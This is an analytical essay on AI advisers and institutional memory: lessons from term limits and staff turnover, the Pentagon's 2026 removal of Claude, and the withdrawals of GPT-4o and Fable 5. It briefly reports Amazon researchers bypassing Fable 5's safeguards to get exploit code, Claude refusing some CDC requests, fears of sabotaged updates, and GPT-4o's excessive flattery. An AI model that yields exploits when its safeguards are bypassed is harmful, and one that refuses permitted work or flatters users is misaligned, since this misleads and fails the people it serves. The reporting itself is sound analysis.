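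In 1990, California voters passed Proposition 140, which limited legislators to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate. *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser, 2004), written for the Public Policy Institute of California, compared legislative records from before and after the limits took effect. It traced 1,920 bills through four sessions and found that, after the limits, committees let through many more of the bills they received, and more of their work was rewritten later in the process. The Senate also nearly doubled its "hijacking" of Assembly bills, which means deleting a bill's contents and putting in something else.

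The legislature's control over the executive also weakened. Cain and Kousser examined three areas of the state budget line by line over four budget cycles and found that the legislature had become much less able to rewrite the governor's proposals. Legislators sent agencies fewer requests for information after passing a budget and ordered fewer and narrower audits.

Individual newcomers did not seem any slower than their predecessors. Cain and Kousser compared members first elected in 1986 with those first elected in 1996, and the share of their bills that passed was about the same from the start. A training institute for new members made no difference to that share. The loss was collective, because committees changed members and leaders so often that few people in the room remembered how an agency had behaved the last time or what it had promised.

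Legislators could have relied on their staff for that memory, but the evidence on whether they did is mixed. Niemi and Rulison report that legislators under term limits tend to hire more experienced staff. Bills in California became broader and more complex after the limits, perhaps because members relied more on staff to draft them. That would suggest some influence moved to advisers who stayed. But the Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Alan Greenblatt, finds little sign that staff used the turnover to impose their own views. Staff often changed as fast as legislators did. California's Proposition 140 also cut the legislature's spending, and the cuts fell hardest on nonpartisan experts, so the effect of losing experienced members is hard to separate from the effect of losing their advisers.

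New members needed information from lobbyists but were also more suspicious of them, and every few years a lobbyist's best contacts had to leave. A former legislator who had become a lobbyist told Greenblatt that he often skipped the legislature and went straight to agency heads, who could "outwait and outlast anyone and everyone on the playing field".

Niemi and Rulison find no clear evidence that term-limited legislatures pass better or worse laws, so all this might matter less than it seems. But the quality of a law is hard to measure, and a legislature that seldom orders audits is likely to discover fewer failures.

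### What it costs when the staff go too

*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), by the economists Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco, examines what happens in Brazilian municipalities when a new party wins the mayor's office and replaces much of the staff. Because places that vote out their mayor may already have worse services, the study looks at very close elections, comparing municipalities where the ruling party just lost with those where it just held on. These two groups should be similar on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the change of party.

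Municipalities where a new party took power replaced many more managers and ordinary staff, across several public services, than those where the old party stayed. Test scores in their municipal schools then fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations relative to the other municipalities. This effect is small for any one child, since it would move a pupil in the middle of the distribution down by two or three percentile points, but it reaches every municipal school in the town.

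The most useful part of the study is a second comparison, with schools in the same towns that the municipality doesn't run and whose staff the new mayor can't replace. Test scores at those schools did not fall. If the election itself or some upheaval in the town had been harming pupils, scores should have fallen there too, so the most likely cause is the turnover of school staff. Head teachers and teachers do far more than advise, and parties in Brazil may replace people for reasons that would not apply elsewhere. Still, the study comes close to isolating the harm done by a change of leader when the staff leave as well, and it suggests that much of that harm is avoidable if they stay.

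### An AI adviser with a long memory

If a ministry keeps its AI adviser when the minister changes, the new minister inherits the adviser's standing instructions and stored memory, and perhaps a record of every question the last minister asked and every answer it gave. Something similar has already happened in the US, where agencies used Claude under both Biden and Trump.

The Brazilian and Californian studies make it easy to see the case for keeping all of it. On the first morning, the minister could ask why the ministry abandoned a plan for a new port and get an answer with the relevant papers attached, without anyone having to track down a former adviser who left angry. Where nearly half of departing appointees have served less than a year, a memory that doesn't leave with them is valuable. It would be especially useful to a body like California's Assembly, whose members learned quickly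 but had no one to tell them what had happened before they arrived.

Such a memory holds only what people typed into it. If the port plan died because two ministers disliked each other, the system may confidently give the official reason instead. The supplier may also have replaced the model version since then, in which case a different version will be interpreting the old notes for the new minister.

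One argument against keeping the same AI adviser when leaders change is that it may still follow the previous leader's standing instructions. For example, a finance minister might tell the system to treat the central bank's inflation forecasts as too pessimistic and to open every summary with the effect on growth. Two years later, a successor might read those summaries each morning without knowing about either instruction. A competent permanent secretary would notice that the new minister had campaigned against inflation and would change the briefing. The AI system may well carry on as before until someone edits the instructions, so the previous minister's views would still shape the advice the new one receives.

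New ministers are badly placed to catch this because they don't yet know what a balanced summary would look like. Inexperience left new legislators similarly badly placed to challenge an agency's budget. If the term-limit studies are any guide, influence will drift toward the people who understand the system and stay, most likely the officials who maintain the prompts and the supplier's engineers. They would benefit even without a hidden agenda, because the minister has to ask them what the system is doing.

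An AI adviser is, however, much easier to examine in some ways than a permanent secretary. The new minister's office can print the system's standing instructions, delete some of them, and ask it the same question with its memory on and off. The office can't make that comparison with an official, who can't forget the last government on request. These checks won't reveal a bias that came from further training of the model, and no minister will read ten thousand stored notes. But they should catch a blunt instruction, such as one to distrust the central bank, if someone thinks to run them in the busy first weeks.

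Wiping the AI's whole memory at each handover would remove the predecessor's instructions, but it would also remove the records that the new minister needs. A better compromise might be to treat the instructions like political appointees and the factual records like career staff. The instructions would lapse when the leader leaves, unless the successor reads and renews them, and the records would stay. But memory mixes the two. A note that the last minister dropped the port plan because the unions would never accept it records a decision, but it also contains a political judgment that a new minister with better union relations might want to ignore.

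Confidentiality is harder still. In Britain, the convention on past governments' papers would presumably cover a minister's conversations with an AI system, but a system that draws on those conversations when it answers the next minister could reveal their contents without showing a document. A permanent secretary has to judge every day what can be passed on, and nobody has much experience of whether an AI system can do so reliably. Ministers who expected a leak would ask the official system only safe questions and take the rest elsewhere, which would also make its memory less useful to their successors.

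In the White House, the Presidential Records Act probably covers an AI adviser's memory, since prompts and answers about official business are hard to distinguish from other official records. The memory would then go to the National Archives, and the next president's system would start nearly blank unless the Archives released parts of that memory. If the courts accepted the Trump administration's view of presidential papers, a departing president might claim the memory as private property. An organised memory of four years of decisions could be easier to take away, and more valuable to a successor, than the boxes of documents that the public argument has been about.

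The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most governments in giving an AI adviser a formal seat. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council, which works under the cabinet, and the boards of federal bodies and government companies. Its tasks would include analysing data as decisions came up and giving technical advice.

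The announcement gave no term of office for the system and no procedure for removing it. This may not matter much, because the system only advises, and a prime minister who can announce such a member can presumably dismiss it. The breadth of the appointment is more of a concern. A minister who distrusted the system's advice in cabinet would find the same system on the boards of the bodies that report to the ministry, so a second opinion from them might not be independent. Removing it from the cabinet alone would leave it in place everywhere else. Sheikh Mohammed has been prime minister since 2006, and the first people to inherit the system from a predecessor will probably be new members of those boards.

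## How the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026

The US Defense Department has removed an AI adviser, which the Emirati cabinet has not yet had to do. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude and gave the military six months to phase it out. In early October the department said it had stopped using Claude. Staff had been using it to summarise intelligence, search large datasets and write software, partly in support of a war with Iran. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits made much of the story public.

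### How Claude got in

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, first used Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the department's requirements for classified networks.

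Judge Rita Lin described the later steps in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the department's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches.

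Until the dispute, Claude was the only large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) publicly known to run on the department's classified networks, so analysts who wanted AI help with secret material apparently had only one supplier.

### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision, or for mass surveillance of Americans.

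Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the ban on autonomous warfare mainly by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. He thought AI had made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing rules. He said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered more than once to help remove Claude if the department wanted a different supplier.

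The department believed that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026), a senior official said that the two banned categories had large grey areas, and that the department could not negotiate every use within them or have Claude unexpectedly block one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

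That arrangement is awkward for an army. Claude had already refused some requests in 2025 from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They were using the commercial version, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in military operations beyond its usage policy.

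By mid-February, a person familiar with the talks had told the press that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed a public fight, while the company called the talks productive (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). The official who had complained of grey areas admitted that if the department cut ties, there would "have to be an orderly replacement".

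On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to an Anthropic executive's account that the government did not dispute. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Claude as a danger to the military, even though the second assumed the military could not do without it.

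The Pentagon objected to the terms on which Anthropic supplied Claude, not to the quality of Claude's advice. Anthropic told the court that, outside the negotiations, its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. The case is therefore good evidence about how hard it is to remove an AI adviser, but not about whether a decision-maker would notice that one needed removing.

### From the order to the phase-out

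Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, calling Anthropic a risk to national security, and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. In the same post he said that Anthropic would continue to serve the department for up to six months.

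Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models into classified military settings, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. At least one other supplier was therefore ready to start, although none besides Anthropic had been publicly known to work in those settings.

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the military. The General Services Administration and the federal personnel office cut off access to Claude that same Friday, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude. On 2 March, the first working day after the order, it was asking staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an office would normally do before deciding to turn a system off.

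Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The department was negotiating with Anthropic in private while publicly breaking with it, so anyone in the department who guessed that the order might not last had some reason to.

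Contractors had to choose quickly too. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers and expected little disruption, because no part of its work depended on any single supplier. An investor in defence companies told Capital Brief that those companies read the requirements very strictly and were already replacing Claude. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on anything unrelated to defence.

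The military was slow to start replacing Claude. In mid-March, the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In early June, with more than half of the six months gone, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times's *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

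### The right to stop buying

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results on the designations, but neither ruling required the department to keep buying Claude.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, but her order did not require the department to use Anthropic's products or stop it from moving to another supplier by lawful means (Lin, 2026). Her final ruling came on 27 August, exactly six months after Trump's order. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had no authority to bar contractors from all business with it. But she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". MeriTalk highlighted the same limit in its report on the ruling.

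Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend it while the case went on, partly because the country was at war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that a model with too many constraints might shut down during an operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

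The rulings seem to have made little difference to the phase-out. The department kept removing Claude while the California order was in force. A week after Lin's final ruling, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that had suggested a softer line (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the department had not used ordinary purchasing rules to wind down the relationship. The department could have avoided most of the litigation that way, and it would have ended its own use of Claude without frightening other companies into dropping Anthropic as well.

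Anthropic had much less power to end the department's use of Claude abruptly. Michael had warned in March that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, but Lin found that it couldn't. A model on the department's classified systems is a fixed copy, which Anthropic can't alter or switch off, and the company can't see what users type into it. To supply a newer version, Anthropic has to deliver a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government's lawyers later dropped the claim about live interference and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update.

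This meant the department's old adviser would keep working throughout the notice period even if the supplier was furious. Customers who reach a model through the supplier's own servers don't have that assurance.

### What the Pentagon had to replace

Installing a different model was the quick part of replacing Claude. Scientific American estimates that it takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, called the swap simple. The surrounding software sends the model text and gets text back, so engineers can direct the same requests to another model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon, so removing it didn't require changes to any weapons.

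The slow part of removing Claude was replacing what people had built around it. The clearest example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gives commanders intelligence analysis and helps them choose targets. According to a Reuters report carried by the Air Force Times, Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of its software. Palantir had a strong financial reason to do this work, since its Maven-related contracts with US security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion.

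Prompts don't transfer cleanly between models because each model follows them a little differently. Suppose a workflow asks the model to list the vehicles mentioned in a field report, one per line, and then counts the lines. If a new model begins with an introductory sentence, every count will be one too high. The error is easy to fix once noticed, but somebody has to test every workflow to find such faults, and some will be much less obvious than an extra line.

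Developers on staff had also built their own agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps without supervision. They used these to sift through very large amounts of data, and expected to lose them in the move. This does not quite fit Kahn's picture of Claude as a chatbot. Most likely, the department's use varied from office to office, and the heaviest users had gone well beyond the typical one. Homemade tools like these are also hard for a central office to plan around, since it may not know they exist.

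A replacement then has to pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

Users' knowledge of Claude was the hardest thing to transfer to the new model. People who had worked with Claude for months had learned which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, feared it would rise for a while after the change because users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Power users would be the most exposed, since they had built the most elaborate workflows and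 knew Claude's weaknesses best.

Progress reports would not show this problem, because a department can announce that it has moved all of its work to a new system while its staff still know little about that system.

### How staff responded

Many of the people who had to carry out the order didn't want to. One contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The same contractor called Claude the best model available and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Reuters does not report any test of this, and a contractor who has spent a year learning one system may well underrate its rivals.

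Some staff delayed the switch because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving straight to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Both groups were hedging against a reversal by the government. If enough people hedge like this, an order to stop using an AI system can fail because nobody expects it to last.

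An official told Reuters that staff were complying with the removal of Claude because "no one wants to end their career over this", though the official thought the change wasteful. Few private firms could put that much pressure on their employees over a choice of software.

For a time, some staff who had used Claude to query large datasets did this by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This was slower, but those offices could still do that particular task without AI, less than two years after Claude had arrived.

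### How the forecasts turned out

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that everything on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Constantin (2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*) also reported the 90% figure.

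A few weeks later, the Pentagon stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, according to a BBC story of 5 October relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of several systems. The Korean article gives the delay as about two months, but 5 October is only five weeks after the end of August.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | What happened |
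|---|---|---|
| Military phase-out within six months | Trump, 27 February | About seven months |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Joe Saunders, March | The department reported finishing the whole move in about seven months |
| A settlement before the deadline | An agency's chief information officer, March | No settlement, and the lawsuits continued |
| Completion by the end of September | Emil Michael, 10 September | The department said in early October that use had ended |

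Trump's deadline turned out to be closer than Saunders's estimate, though it had looked like bluster in February. Saunders may still have been right about the usual pace. The department approves its own classified systems, so it could review the replacements first or accept more risk than usual, and in wartime it had a strong motive to do both. Palantir's platform was also already running on those networks, so perhaps only the new model needed a full review, while Saunders may have been estimating the time to replace an entire system. The public accounts don't explain how the department certified the new models, so it is hard to say how much time it saved through efficiency and how much through lighter checking.

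The 90 percent figure is also ambiguous, because Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If Maven had moved months earlier, the remaining tenth may have been small or awkward uses, which are often the slowest to move.

Michael's claim about Maven matters most, because Maven was the hardest known part of the removal. If Palantir did rebuild it months before September, large AI systems may be easier to change than the complaints from staff and contractors suggested. But Michael gave no exact date, and he had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had an interest in making the move look easy. It is also unclear which systems caused the late finish.

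Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, in April, during the phase-out. The department was dropping Anthropic as a supplier but apparently still wanted a product that no other company sold. It's unclear whether the agency had stopped using Mythos by October.

### Several suppliers in place of one

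The department replaced a supplier in about seven months, under conditions that few other organisations could reproduce. The president ordered the change in public and threatened the old supplier with prosecution if it obstructed the handover. The department could approve the replacements itself, and several rich rivals competed for the work, one of them within hours. A hospital or a city council has none of these advantages, but it also has no classified networks, so it would skip the reviews that Saunders expected to take longest. Seven months is therefore a rough guide for an office planning its own exit, which could take more or less time.

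The full cost of replacing Claude isn't known. It includes Palantir's rebuilding work, the agents that developers expected to lose, the hours that staff spent in Excel and any errors they missed while learning the new models. Much of this will never appear in a budget. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, if they came back into force, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but that loss would fall on the supplier, not the user. If a user should leave only when the gain exceeds the switching cost, then whether the department's decision was justified depends almost entirely on how much it valued having no restrictions, which no outsider can measure in dollars.

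After changing supplier, Hegseth's department still had to negotiate a company's restrictions on how it could use AI. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it had to amend its agreement after a backlash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models. He said they also found Grok much faster than either. Even if he reported their views accurately, he was comparing new models with one the department was removing. AI improved quickly in 2026, so they might have liked a newer Claude better too.

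He also said that one of the department's mistakes was being "solely reliant on one model", which would have left it in trouble if that model had fallen behind its rivals. The department now buys from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Having three suppliers should make it easier to drop one, because the other two have already passed the security reviews and some staff will already know their quirks. Having several suppliers helps much less if each system still depends on a single model. If Palantir has simply rewritten Maven's prompts to suit ChatGPT, leaving OpenAI would mean rewriting them again.

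The department did not return to human advice, and there is no sign that it considered doing so. At the conference where Michael spoke, one official complained that the government's tools were still too limited. That official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours at work, mostly because GenAI.mil did not allow agents or connect to an email inbox. Another official had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule was meant to make them learn a new skill, and it probably will. But a team that follows it for a few years will have less practice at working without AI, so Excel may be a poor fallback the next time the department has to drop a supplier.

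## GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5, withdrawn without their users' consent

The Pentagon chose to stop using Claude and set its own deadline. Most people who rely on an AI adviser have less say, because the model runs on the supplier's computers and the supplier can switch it off. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days, and withdrew it again in February 2026. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launching it, because of an order from the US government. Each withdrawal was only a version change, since users could switch to another model from the same supplier. But they had not asked for the change, and many of them were happy with the adviser they lost.

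### OpenAI removes GPT-4o and brings it back

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 451 days from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default model. Most users lost GPT-4o immediately, with no period when they could use both models.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One creative professional, who had treated GPT-4o as a business partner, called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Others had named the model and thought of it as a friend. One of them wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

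OpenAI soon relented and let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move important work, such as generating creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

Users who got GPT-4o back could not be sure they were always talking to it. In late September, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system might switch models partway through a conversation if it became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. The people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant were therefore probably the most likely to be moved to a different model.

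OpenAI had its own reasons for moving people off GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had reversed an update that made the model too flattering, and it later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. An adviser who agrees with everything is pleasant to work with, so the client may never want to replace it, and only the supplier may be inclined to. But OpenAI also said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used, and users couldn't tell how much each motive counted.

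### Retirement with two weeks' notice

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 641 days after its release. The company said it was withdrawing the model because it had used the protesters' feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a choice of tones and a control for warmth, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day.

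The 0.1% figure may make the remaining users look more marginal than they were. It appears to be a share of all ChatGPT users, but OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. If, hypothetically, 5% of users subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is also several hundred thousand people.

Organisations got more time than individuals. According to OpenAI, business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o for an extra 49 days, until 3 April, inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task. Individual users, such as a novelist with an equally elaborate routine in ordinary chats, had only the original fifteen days. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar grace period for other old models, during which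 organisations can adapt their workflows.

Users kept their old conversations, but a newer model would continue them. Developers could still reach a form of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that had been updated to match the one in ChatGPT. In August 2026, Wu found that the most recent fixed copy still available dated from November 2024. A determined user could therefore keep talking to a version of GPT-4o, but not the one they had used in ChatGPT.

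### Two studies of the protest

Lai collected every English-language post on X that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, excluding advertisements and duplicates, which left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all and tagged each with whichever of ten codes applied.

About 13% of the posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning the writer had built work around the model. Some described spending a lot of time learning its quirks and developing prompts that suited it. About 27% expressed relational attachment, in which the writer treated GPT-4o as a companion. About 6% expressed both, so about two-thirds expressed neither.

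The 13% is the more relevant group for an office with an AI adviser, since it resembles the Pentagon staff who had built workflows with Claude. The groups are hard to separate, however, because a person who trusts a model with a business decision may well also enjoy its company.

Lai then asked whether part of the anger came from the way OpenAI had made the change. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts with openly coercive words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with expressions of grief. Perhaps OpenAI would have faced fewer demands about rights, but just as much mourning, if it had kept both models available for a while. The study can't test this because it covers only one abrupt removal, with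 no gradual one for comparison.

Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and in every language, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, excluding replies. Wu defined each category and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, classify the posts. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to interpret, about 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

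| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate substitute | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

Nearly half the posts made a specific demand. The most common, in 46% of those posts, was for OpenAI to explain major changes and answer users' concerns. Another 42% wanted access to GPT-4o kept or restored, and 12% wanted a fairer transition, with reasonable notice and a replacement that worked. About 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy. For every post that asked only for GPT-4o, three made only other demands.

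Users rarely wrote about leaving. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also noticed few stories of people moving to a rival. Lai attributes this to users thinking of their companion as something that existed only on OpenAI's platform, so taking it elsewhere made no sense to them. Another possible explanation is that people who had happily moved to another model had no reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

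### Why neither study measures how common dependence is

Sampling bias affects every percentage in both studies. Lai and Wu studied people who used a hashtag calling for GPT-4o's return, and a user who switched to GPT-5 without trouble would rarely have used it. Estimates based on these posts therefore tend to overstate how common dependence was among all users. They could also understate some kinds of dependence. A small firm whose invoicing relied on GPT-4o would be more likely to email OpenAI's support staff than to join a campaign on X.

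Both studies also count posts rather than people. Accounts in Lai's study averaged about four posts each and those in Wu's about ten, so a few prolific writers could shift the shares. People also write for an audience, as Lai points out, and may exaggerate their grief.

In a third study, *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts and comments from two days in August 2025 and classed 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones as expressions of attachment. Lai used different search terms and a different definition, and found 27% among English posts from about the same time. These shares depend on whose posts a researcher collects, so none of the three is the true rate of attachment, even among protesters.

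Wu's sorting also needs further checking. So far Wu has compared several AI models with one human reader, on 200 posts and only for the reasons. Agreement between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 on the six main reasons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to trust the broad pattern, but the order of the middle rows in the table could easily change. Lai's two human coders agreed with each other much more closely.

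The studies are better evidence of what dependence on a model consists of. Someone estimating how much a future model retirement would harm users could use them to decide what to ask about, but would then have to ask a random sample of users.

### Why an order about foreigners removed Fable 5 for everyone

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. It released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a government order to stop any foreign national from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers.

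The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that its own older models and some competitors' models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but it named the models, so anyone with access to them could check the claim.

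Outsiders disagreed about the reason for the order. Some saw it as further punishment after the Pentagon dispute. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that Amodei had resisted.

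The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everybody, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown.

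Checking each person's passport would not have fully solved the problem either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies connect Claude to their own tools. Requests then come from the company's software, perhaps on behalf of employees unknown to Anthropic. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national inside the country access to controlled technology can itself count as an export.

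Willison (2026), a developer, recorded the cut-off in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title. Willison's script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and stopped at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. The error message included instructions for users to switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

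### What customers lost for nineteen days

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, on 12 June and apologised for the disruption. Copilot customers could still use Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

There is little evidence of how much work the shutdown interrupted. GitHub had been introducing Fable 5 gradually and had left it off by default for organisations, so many may never have turned it on. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) reports European executives' alarm at what a foreign government could do, but no measured losses. Marc Warner, the chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, said "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the US could cut off access. Warner was talking about access to American AI systems in general, and losing that would matter far more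 to a European business than losing one new model.

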